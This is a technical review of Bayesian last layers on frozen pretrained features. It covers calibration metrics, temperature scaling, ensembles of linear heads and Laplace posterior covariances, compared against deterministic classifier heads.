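# Bayesian last layers on frozen pretrained features, and when they improve uncertainty over deterministic heads

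## Frozen encoders, classifier heads and measures of uncertainty

A Bayesian last layer is the final layer of a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. It suits the way people now build many classifiers, which is to take an encoder (a large network already trained on a great deal of data), keep its weights fixed, or "frozen", and train only a small layer, the head, on top of it for the task at hand. A head with a single set of weights, called a deterministic head, often has about the same accuracy as a Bayesian one. If the Bayesian head is worth its added complexity, the reason is that it gives better probabilities for its answers or behaves better on inputs that look nothing like the training data.

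### From an input to class probabilities

The encoder turns an input $x$, say a photograph, into a list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x)$. The head multiplies that vector by a matrix $W$ with one row $w_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. The result is one score per class, the logit $z_k = w_k^\top \phi(x)$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(y=k \mid x, W) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top \phi(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j^\top \phi(x))}$$

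Training looks for the $W$ that makes the observed labels probable. Over $N$ labelled examples it minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, W)$$

Because the encoder is frozen, it has to process each image only once. *CanViT* (2026), a computer vision paper, computed features with DINOv3, a family of pretrained image encoders, and saved them to disk before training its linear heads. Those heads matched or beat the best accuracy that DINOv3's developers had reported for the same encoders. A linear head trained this way is also called a linear probe. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), which compares encoders on microscope images of dividing cells, recommends linear probing particularly when labels are scarce, because it has so few parameters to fit. The data also constrain $W$ least when labels are scarce.

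### A distribution over the head's weights

Minimising the loss returns one matrix, though many others would fit the examples nearly as well. A Bayesian head keeps all of them in play, weighted by how plausible they are. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the weights might be before any data arrive. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, use a Gaussian, and the simplest choice is one centred on zero with the same variance for every weight, $p(W) = \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^{-1} I)$. The number $\alpha$ is the prior precision. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the labelled data $\mathcal{D}$ into a posterior:

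$$p(W \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(W) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(y_n \mid x_n, W)$$

Minus the logarithm of the right-hand side is, up to a constant, $N L(W) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2$. That is cross-entropy plus weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. So a deterministic head trained with weight decay already sits at the peak of this posterior, and the two heads differ in whether the rest of the distribution takes part in the prediction. For a Bayesian head it does:

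$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid \mathcal{D})\, dW \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, W_s)$$

The right-hand version draws $S$ weight matrices from the posterior, computes the softmax for each and averages the probabilities. When the posterior is narrow, the draws are nearly identical and the average gives almost the same probabilities as the deterministic head. Whether averaging changes the predictions therefore depends on the posterior's covariance, which describes how wide it is along each direction of feature space.

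With a softmax, neither the posterior nor the integral has a closed form. Methods therefore replace the posterior with a tractable distribution, usually a Gaussian, which is called a variational posterior when it is fitted by optimisation.

### Noise in the labels and doubt about the weights

A prediction can be uncertain because the labels are noisy, as when two pathologists disagree about the same slide (aleatoric uncertainty), or because the examples so far are consistent with several values of $W$ (epistemic uncertainty). More data will reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

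A single softmax output cannot tell them apart. Suppose that for one input every weight draw gives a two-class problem the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, while for another input half of the draws give 0.95 and the other half 0.05. Both averages are 0.5. The difference lies in the spread, and a standard decomposition, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, set out in their survey, puts a number on it:

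$$H\big[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{W}\big[H[p(y \mid x, W)]\big] + \mathrm{MI}(y; W \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is largest for evenly spread probabilities. The total is 0.69 for both inputs (natural logarithms). For the input where all draws agree on 0.5, all of it is expected entropy, the part due to label noise. For the input where the draws conflict, only 0.20 is expected entropy, and the remaining 0.49 is mutual information, the part due to the weights. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, built a cleaner demonstration with synthetic clusters of points and a test point midway between them. As they moved the clusters together, uncertainty about the model fell and label noise rose, but the softmax output stayed at equal probabilities.

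Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its features. For example, if a frozen encoder discards the detail that would separate two classes, their feature vectors overlap, and the head can only treat the overlap as label noise, however many examples it is trained on.

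Freezing the encoder also leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves. The calculation treats $\phi(x)$ as exact, although another training run of the encoder would have produced different features. Gillis and Trappenberg count this among the limitations of last-layer methods, but how much it harms uncertainty estimates is disputed. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, replaced networks with approximations that are linear in the weights, then compared uncertainty over all the weights with uncertainty over the last layer alone on regression, classification and language tasks. The last layer did about as well with much less computation. In their theory, which covers randomly initialised networks, the full set of weights has an advantage only when the number of data points far exceeds the network's width, and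 in their experiments that advantage disappeared after training.

This is decent evidence that a Bayesian treatment of the earlier layers of one given network adds little. It is less relevant to uncertainty about the features, because both sides of the comparison start from the same network and so can't measure how much separately trained encoders would disagree. The older evidence is also inconclusive. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Brosse and colleagues as showing that last-layer methods perform comparably to a full Bayesian network, but Gillis and Trappenberg cite the same study as showing that dropout in the last layer gives only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network or an ensemble of separately trained networks.

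### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the most probable class is the true one. It does not depend on how large that probability is, so comparing the heads' uncertainty requires scores that take the probability into account.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy formula applied to held-out examples: the average of minus the log of the probability given to the true class. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the vector of predicted probabilities and the vector that has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

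$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p(k \mid x_n) - \mathbf{1}[y_n = k]\big)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Some papers leave out the division by $K$, so Brier scores from different papers may need rescaling before comparison.

NLL and the Brier score are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that NLL goes to infinity if a single true class receives probability zero, so a few mislabelled test examples can dominate it. The Brier score, by contrast, is bounded. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because any distortion of the probabilities that keeps the same class on top leaves it unchanged.

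Expected calibration error (ECE) asks a narrower question, whether stated confidence matches observed accuracy. Confidence here is the probability of the top class. The evaluator sorts the test inputs into $B$ bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of equal width, and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the number of inputs $n_b$ it holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

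### Nine right out of ten

Suppose two heads on a two-class problem each classify 9 of 10 test cases correctly, with head A always giving confidence 0.99 and head B always giving 0.90. Head A's negative log-likelihood (NLL) is $-(0.9 \ln 0.99 + 0.1 \ln 0.01) \approx 0.47$, and head B's is $-(0.9 \ln 0.90 + 0.1 \ln 0.10) \approx 0.33$. Nearly all of A's loss comes from its one mistake, which contributes 4.6 before averaging, compared with 2.3 for B's mistake. A's expected calibration error (ECE) is $|0.90 - 0.99| = 0.09$, and B's is 0.

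Head C also gets nine of the ten cases right. It gives 0.99 confidence to eight predictions, all correct, and 0.51 to the other two, one of which is wrong.

| Head | Confidence | Accuracy | NLL | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 on all ten | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.098 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.90 on all ten | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.090 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.99 on eight, 0.51 on two | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.01 |

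C is the most useful of the three because anyone who double-checks its two doubtful answers will catch the mistake. C ranks first on NLL and the Brier score but behind B on ECE.

The decomposition of the Brier score explains the disagreement. Lane decomposes strictly proper scores into reliability (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) minus resolution (how far accuracy varies between groups of different confidence) plus the uncertainty inherent in the outcomes. If the outcome is whether the head was right, the uncertainty term is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ for all three heads. Poor reliability adds 0.008 to A's score, while resolution subtracts 0.04 from C's. ECE has no resolution term.

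Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted on held-out data, turns A into B with a divisor of about 2.1. No single divisor can turn B into C, because B's ten confidences are equal and stay equal after any division. Turning B into C requires information about which inputs are doubtful, and a Bayesian head can provide it only if its logits vary more across weight draws on those inputs than on the rest.

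### Why ECE needs company

A head that ignores its input and always predicts the class frequencies can have an ECE of zero, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, and *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, both point out. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that a constant forecast can even score better than the true probabilities. Suppose each of $T$ yes-or-no cases has its own true probability, drawn uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3. Always forecasting 0.5 gives an ECE that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Forecasting every true probability exactly gives an ECE of at least 1/3 without binning, because no two forecasts are equal and each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Binning reduces this error by pooling similar forecasts, but Hartline and colleagues show that the constant forecast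 still scores better.

ECE can also jump when forecasts barely change. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), a predictor gives probability 1/2 to both of two equally common inputs, one always labeled 0 and the other always labeled 1. Its ECE is zero. If both forecasts move slightly toward their labels, the unbinned error rises to almost 1/2, although the forecasts have improved. Binned ECE jumps in the same way when a forecast crosses a bin's edge. It also depends heavily on the number of bins, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) lists several studies that found binned estimates biased and sensitive to such choices. Lane adds that the measured value falls as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration has not changed. Two heads' ECEs are comparable only on the same test set with the same bins, and even then a difference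 of a percentage point is worth checking against NLL before relying on it.

### Scoring the recognition of unfamiliar inputs

None of these scores works for an input from outside the label set, such as a photograph of a street shown to a classifier of animals, because the input has no true class. For these out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, researchers instead measure how well some number the classifier produces separates them from ordinary inputs. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the usual baseline, the highest softmax probability.

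AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen OOD one. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, so lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper to use FPR95, proposed a detector that cut it from 34.7% to 4.3%. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, treats ordinary inputs as the positive class. Swapping the two classes changes FPR95 but not AUROC.

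Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a network can do well on them and still be far too confident on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, against photographs of scenes. The AUROC was 95%, yet the network's average confidence on the scene photographs was 72%. A Bayesian head can improve either the ranking or the confidence levels without improving the other.

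### How last-layer methods developed

In 1992, David MacKay developed a practical Bayesian treatment of all the weights in a neural network. This took too much computation as networks grew, and treating only the last layer as Bayesian reduced it. If the features are fixed and a numerical target has Gaussian noise, the head is Bayesian linear regression and its posterior can be computed exactly. In 2015, Jasper Snoek and colleagues fitted this regression to a trained network's features to guide the search for good training settings.

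A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, governed by a kernel that measures how similar two inputs are. Andrew Gordon Wilson and colleagues introduced deep kernel learning in 2016, which computes this kernel on a neural network's features and trains the network and kernel together. The Bayesian linear head is also a Gaussian process, with the inner product of two feature vectors as its kernel.

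Work on large classifiers moved to approximations. Kristiadi and colleagues showed in 2020 that making only the last layer Bayesian reduces the overconfidence of common networks. In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues packaged the Laplace approximation for use on networks that have already been trained. This approximation is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Harrison and colleagues replaced sampling with a closed-form training objective in 2024, and one of their training modes fits the head on frozen features. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) applies the closed-form approach to heads for ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, on recent pretrained encoders. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) also keeps the encoder frozen but models uncertainty in the network's internal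 activations instead of the head.

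## What a calibrated deterministic head already achieves

Dividing a deterministic head's logits by one well-chosen number takes almost no computation and removes much of its overconfidence. A Bayesian head should therefore be compared with this rescaled head, not just with a raw softmax.

### How a head becomes overconfident

If a head classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its weights by a number $c > 1$ lowers the loss on every one of them. In a two-class problem, the loss on an example becomes $\ln(1 + e^{-cm})$, where $m$ is the margin by which the true class leads in the logits. Training therefore keeps enlarging the weights until weight decay or the end of training stops it. But the head misclassifies some new inputs, and the loss on a mistake by the same margin is $\ln(1 + e^{cm})$, which is roughly $cm$ and grows without limit, so the scale that suits the training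 examples is too large for new ones.

The size of the excess depends on how much easier the training examples are than new inputs. Training an encoder on the same labelled images as the head moves the features of those images away from the boundaries between classes, but does not do this for new images. Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, trained a large convolutional network from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Its NLL was 0.12 on the training images and 2.26 on the test images, so a head fitted to those training features is fitted to much easier examples than the ones it will be used on.

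An encoder pretrained on other data has not fitted the new task's labels, so its features have the same distribution on training and test images. Only the head can overfit. A linear head can fit any labels when there are no more examples than feature dimensions (barring coincidences such as duplicate points), as with 1,024 features and ten examples for each of 100 classes. Weight decay then limits the size of the logits, and the resulting head can be quite well calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes on pretrained encoders had an average ECE of 0.034 to 0.038 on clean satellite images before any correction.

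### One divisor for all logits

Temperature scaling replaces the softmax with

$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

where $T$ is a positive number, the same for every input. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities and values below 1 sharpen them. If $z_a > z_b$, then $z_a/T > z_b/T$, so the classes keep their order and the predicted class never changes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove the converse too: among methods that apply a linear map to the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that always leaves the predicted class alone.

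The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise NLL on a calibration set, labelled examples that the head did not train on. With $\beta = 1/T$ and $n$ such examples, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log \sum_{k} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i y_i}\Big]$$

and its derivative is

$$\mathcal{L}'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_{k} p_\beta(k \mid x_i)\, z_{ik} - z_{i y_i}\Big].$$

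The second derivative is the average variance of the logits under the tempered probabilities. Variance is never negative, so the loss is convex and easy to minimise. At the minimum, the average logit under the tempered probabilities equals the average logit of the true class.

Head A gave confidence 0.99 to ten cases and got nine right. If the other class has logit 0, the top class has logit $m = \ln(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.60$. The true class has logit $m$ nine times and 0 once, which averages $0.9m$, so the condition at the minimum requires a tempered confidence of 0.9. This gives $m/T = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$ and $T \approx 2.09$. Dividing head A's logits by this $T$ gives head B.

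In practice, ten cases are far too few to fit a temperature. Head C's eight confident predictions were all correct, so the best temperature for its ten cases is about 0.46, which raises those eight from 0.99 to 0.99995. A later mistake at that confidence would have an NLL of about 10 instead of 4.6. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the calibration set contains no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as $\beta$ grows and the best temperature is zero. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, or adding a slight penalty.

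A deterministic head can also do better than temperature scaling. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller et al., 2026) compared dozens of after-the-fact corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, and ranked them by the change in Brier score. A correction that uses only the classifier's probabilities cannot make them separate the cases better, so any improvement in the score must come from better calibration. Any separation that the correction destroys worsens the score. Histogram-style corrections did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse.

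On 20 multiclass image experiments, the uncorrected classifier beat fewer than 20% of its competitors. Structured matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a carefully regularised full matrix instead of dividing them by a single number, beat nearly 95%. Less carefully regularised matrices barely improved on temperature scaling across the multiclass benchmarks, despite having $K(K+1)$ parameters for $K$ classes. Applying a matrix to the logits of a linear head produces another linear head, so matrix scaling partially refits the head on held-out data. If a Bayesian head only matches this refit, its distribution over weights provides no benefit beyond what a second fitting step could.

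### Training the head to be calibrated

Another option is to change the loss that the head trains on. A 2026 benchmark, *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features*, tested this on linear probes in 15 combinations of dataset and encoder, and the winning loss depended on the family of encoder:

| Encoder | What helped |
|---|---|
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | Where anything helped, a direct penalty on the gap between confidence and accuracy |
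| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | Little that was reliable beyond temperature scaling |
| Convolutional networks trained in the same domain | Losses that reweight examples by confidence or margin |

The third row fits the account above, since an encoder trained in the same domain is most likely to have features that fit its training examples better than new ones. The DINOv2 row matters most for Bayesian heads. If relearning the whole head under a calibration loss gains little over dividing the logits by one constant, a Bayesian head on the same features probably won't improve average calibration much either. It could still help by lowering confidence on particular inputs, or on inputs unlike the training data, but a comparison of deterministic losses can't show whether it does.

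Jordahn and Olmos trained a network end to end, froze its feature layers, and trained three new layers on top using the same data. They also tried a variational version, which adds Gaussian noise to the input of the last layer and trains with an evidence lower bound (ELBO). This version has a distribution over features but a single set of weights, so it is not a Bayesian last layer, though it uses the same sampling and training objective. On each dataset, test accuracy differed by at most 0.7 points across all versions.

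| Head | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL | SVHN ECE | SVHN NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.88 | 0.494 | 21.74 | 2.259 | 3.48 | 0.287 |
| Original with temperature | 4.40 | 0.297 | 15.24 | 1.371 | 1.88 | 0.193 |
| Retrained | 2.18 | 0.248 | 7.07 | 1.133 | 0.43 | 0.184 |
| Retrained, variational (10 samples) | 1.27 | 0.262 | 5.83 | 1.202 | 0.47 | 0.220 |

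Retraining the head gave better ECE and NLL than temperature scaling on all three datasets. The variational version improved ECE further on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but its NLL was worse than the plain retrained head's on all three.

The reason retraining works is less clear. Jordahn and Olmos argue that it does more than ordinary regularisation, because NLL fell on the training set as well (from 0.104 to 0.057 on CIFAR-10). But temperature scaling alone reduced training NLL to 0.063, so softer logits can explain most of the drop. The retrained layers also reached their best validation loss after little more than one epoch on average, so their logits had little time to grow. The size of the advantage is uncertain too. Jordahn and Olmos tried six sizes for the new hidden layer and reported the best configurations, while the original network had one run. The 15% ECE left after temperature scaling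 is also surprisingly high, given that the temperature was fitted to minimise held-out loss.

The gain did not carry over to a pretrained encoder. Jordahn and Olmos fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and its ECE was 2.19%. Retraining the head raised that to 3.47%, while the variational version lowered it to 1.96%. They guess that retraining helps mainly when the features and classifier were trained together from scratch. That agrees with the DINOv2 result, though it rests on one model and one dataset.

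Ray and Srivastava (2026) make a broader case for deterministic models in *VOLTA*. Their network with temperature scaling reached an ECE of 0.010, against 0.044 to 0.102 for ten uncertainty methods. This is weak evidence for frozen encoders, because they trained their own encoder and ran only three seeds. Plain temperature scaling was among the ten methods, so the improvement comes from the whole design.

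### Why an ensemble of linear heads adds little

Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, are a standard way to get better probabilities. Ensembling only the heads seems attractive because the encoder runs only once. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this as the extreme case of networks that share a trunk and then branch, since the heads branch only at the final layer.

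Averaging members' predictions improves NLL only if the members disagree. The negative logarithm is convex, so the NLL of the averaged prediction is never worse than the members' average NLL. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) explains how the size of the gain depends on diversity. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their average NLL is 0.40, while the NLL of the averaged probability, 0.7, is 0.36. If both members give 0.7, the gain is zero.

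Linear heads on identical frozen features have almost no reason to disagree. Each of them minimises the same sum of cross-entropy and weight decay, $J(W) = N L(W) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2$. The logits are linear in $W$ and cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so $L$ is convex in $W$. The weight-decay term is strictly convex, which leaves $J$ with exactly one minimum. Starting weights and the order of the data affect the route there and nothing else. Sixteen heads trained to convergence are sixteen copies of one head. (A deep network has no such guarantee, and its separately trained copies do end up in different places.)

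Experimental results are consistent with the algebra. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer et al., 2024) trained 16 heads on a frozen vision transformer for CIFAR-100 and repeated the training five times. Accuracy was 73.4%, and the spread between runs was 0.0 for accuracy and 0.000 for NLL. A single network trained in full had spreads of 0.3 and 0.019. The ensemble had a better ECE than that network (0.093 against 0.145), but its accuracy was three points lower. The comparison omits a one-head model on the frozen features, so the better ECE may come entirely from freezing the encoder.

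Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, trained 32 linear heads on one set of frozen features and scored how different their weight vectors were, from 0 for parallel to 1 for perpendicular. On a small convolutional network the score was 0.037, so the vectors were nearly parallel. The convexity of the training problem is enough to explain this similarity. The paper attributes it to gradients that the heads share through the encoder, but a frozen encoder receives no gradients.

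The heads' remaining disagreement was also a poor signal of whether an image came from a different dataset. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 81% for similar images and 86% for very different ones, compared with 86% and 91% for the highest softmax probability of a single ordinary classifier. Forcing the heads' weights apart raised the ensemble's AUROC to 84% and 89%. Using a penalty to force their internal activations apart brought the ensemble level with the single classifier, but required an extra layer in each head.

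So variety among heads has to come from something other than the optimiser, such as training each head on a different resample of the data. A Bayesian head gets variety from its posterior, whose width does not depend on where training stops.

### A fair comparison

A Bayesian head usually has more settings than a linear probe, and the extra tuning alone can make it outperform the probe. Both heads should therefore use the same stored features and get the same number of tuning runs. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), which compares encoders of brain scans, has a reasonable recipe for the deterministic head. It standardises the features with statistics from the training set only, tries nine regularisation strengths from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{3}$ and keeps the one with the best validation log loss. Choosing by accuracy would ignore the quality of the probabilities. The Bayesian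 head should then also get nine settings, for instance of the prior precision.

Both heads should also get a temperature, fitted on the same held-out examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that scaling log-probabilities gives the same result as scaling logits, so a head that averages over weight draws can be scaled by replacing its averaged probabilities $p_k$ with $p_k^{1/T} / \sum_j p_j^{1/T}$. Scores before and after scaling are both worth reporting. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites evidence that some losses designed for calibration give worse results once temperature scaling or a similar correction follows. If a Bayesian head scores better only before scaling, fitting a temperature to the deterministic head provides the same benefit with less compute.

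NLL and the Brier score should decide the comparison, with ECE as a supplement on identical bins. Small differences in them need repeated runs, and pairing makes the repeats count for more. Gillis and Spadon run every method on the same ten seeds, take the difference within each seed and call it significant when

$$|t| = \frac{|\bar{d}|}{s_d / \sqrt{10}} \ge 2.26,$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean difference and $s_d$ its standard deviation. Suppose one head's NLL is lower by 0.004 on average and the difference varies by 0.005 between seeds. Then $t$ is about 2.5, and the gain passes. If the NLL of each head varied by 0.02 from seed to seed, an unpaired test would miss it.

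A converged linear head does not depend on its starting weights, so ten seeds that change only the initialisation will give nearly identical results and a misleadingly small error bar. Drawing a new training subset for each seed avoids this and also tests the heads with few labelled examples.

The last check is whether the heads differ in accuracy. NLL and the Brier score depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so a head that classifies better will usually score better on both, even if its uncertainty is no more informative. On Tiny ImageNet, Jordahn and Olmos's variational head was better calibrated than the fine-tuned transformer, but it was also more accurate (86.7% against 85.5%). If accuracies differ by more than the variation between seeds, the gain in NLL may come from better classification, which a bigger or better-tuned deterministic head might also achieve.

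## Where the variance of a last layer comes from

Linear heads trained on the same frozen features all converge to the same weights, so the variance of a Bayesian head has to come from the width of the posterior around those weights. The curvature of the training loss determines that width. For a linear head, a short calculation predicts which inputs will get uncertain logits and how fast the uncertainty shrinks as labels accumulate.

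### From curvature to covariance

Take a two-class problem with a single weight vector $w$, so that the logit is $z = w^\top \phi(x)$ and the probability of class 1 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training minimises cross-entropy plus weight decay:

$$J(w) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, w) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first derivative of one example's loss with respect to its logit is $p - y$, where the label $y$ is 0 or 1. The second derivative is $c = p(1-p)$, the curvature. It is 0.25 if the head gives the example a probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so examples that the head already classifies confidently constrain the weights least. Because the logit is linear in $w$, the second derivatives with respect to the weights form the matrix $c\,\phi\phi^\top$. The outer product $\phi\phi^\top$ is a $d \times d$ table with the product of every pair of features.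 Weight decay adds $\alpha$ to each diagonal entry, and the total over the training set is

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \alpha I + \sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n\, \phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top.$$

At the trained weights $\hat{w}$ the first derivatives of $J$ are zero, so nearby

$$J(w) \approx J(\hat{w}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - \hat{w})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (w - \hat{w}).$$

The posterior is proportional to $e^{-J(w)}$, so approximating $J$ by a quadratic around its minimum $\hat{w}$ gives a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, $\mathcal{N}(\hat{w}, \Sigma)$. The inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the prior precision plus one curvature-weighted outer product per training example.

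Last-layer Laplace applies the Laplace approximation to the head alone. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes it as a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, with every earlier weight fixed at its trained value. It is the simplest way to get a Bayesian head, because it starts from a deterministic head that is already trained. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux* that the only extra step is to invert the matrix of second derivatives, so the method works even on a downloaded pretrained network.

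The posterior of a linear head on frozen features has only one peak, so the Laplace approximation does not miss other peaks, as it does in a deep network. Its Gaussian can still have the wrong shape. If the training examples are perfectly separable, for instance, very large weights fit them as well as moderate ones do. The true posterior then has a longer tail towards large weights than towards small ones, which a symmetric Gaussian cannot represent.

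For regression with Gaussian noise, the loss is quadratic, so the formula is exact. *CLAPS* (2025) derives it for noise whose variance $h^2(x)$ depends on the input. Each outer product then has weight $1/h^2(x_n)$, so examples with noisier labels narrow the posterior less.

### The variance of a logit

The logit is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, which makes it Gaussian too. Its mean is the deterministic logit $\hat{w}^\top\phi(x)$ and its variance is

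$$v(x) = \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x).$$

The data term $\sum_n c_n \phi_n\phi_n^\top$ has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors $u_i$, directions in feature space, and an eigenvalue $g_i$ for each that grows with how strongly the training features extend along it. In these terms

$$v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{(u_i^\top \phi(x))^2}{\alpha + g_i}.$$

If the training features extend far along a direction, $g_i$ is large and that direction contributes little variance. If they have no component along it, $g_i$ is zero and only the prior limits the contribution. The variance therefore cannot exceed $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2/\alpha$, the prior variance times the squared length of the feature vector. *laplax* (2025), a paper on a software library for these approximations, describes an algorithm that uses this limit as a numerical safeguard, discarding unreliable parts of the covariance until no variance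 exceeds its prior value.

A head with two features makes this concrete. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and all 100 training examples have the feature vector $(1, 1)$ and curvature 0.09. Then

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A new input with features $(1,1)$ has a logit variance of $2/19 \approx 0.11$. An input with features $(1,-1)$ has a variance of 2, which is the cap. Both of its features have ordinary sizes, but no training input combines them that way. The variance also depends on the length of the feature vector. An input with features $(3,3)$ lies in the same familiar direction as $(1,1)$, but its variance is nine times as large, about 0.95.

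With $K$ classes, the curvature of one example becomes a $K \times K$ matrix, and the covariance has a row for each of the $Kd$ weights. For 100 classes and 1,024 features, it would have about 10.5 billion entries, or 42 gigabytes in single precision. The usual ways to shrink it are a diagonal approximation, which keeps only the diagonal of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and a Kronecker-factored approximation, which replaces the data term with the Kronecker product of a $K \times K$ matrix and a $d \times d$ matrix. In this example, those two matrices together have about a million entries.

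Daxberger and colleagues compared these options on small image datasets. More expressive covariances generally did better, the Kronecker-factored version was a good compromise, and diagonal ones did significantly worse. The two-feature head suggests why the diagonal ones did worse. Its diagonal approximation has the entries 10 and 10, which gives both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ a variance of 0.2. The unfamiliar combination no longer has a higher variance, because the approximation drops the off-diagonal entries, which contain the information about which features occur together.

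A last-layer posterior takes little computation. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) computed one on CIFAR-10 in 23 seconds. Predicting the test set then took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the deterministic network. A Kronecker-factored posterior over all layers took 78 seconds to compute and 151 seconds to predict. If the features are already on disk, the posterior for a two-class head requires about $Nd^2 + d^3$ multiplications for $N$ examples and $d$ features. For 100,000 examples and 1,024 features, that is roughly 100 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds.

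### A limit on the total variance

The same formula limits how much logit variance the training inputs can have in total. Multiplying each one's variance by its curvature and adding up gives

$$\sum_{n} c_n v(x_n) = \mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma \sum_n c_n \phi_n\phi_n^\top\Big) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma(\Sigma^{-1} - \alpha I)\big) = d - \alpha\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma \le d,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. However many examples there are, the curvature-weighted variances add up to at most the number of features. Written with the eigenvalues, the sum is

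$$\gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{g_i}{\alpha + g_i}.$$

A direction that the data determine well adds almost 1 to $\gamma$, and a direction left to the prior adds almost 0. MacKay called $\gamma$ the effective number of parameters.

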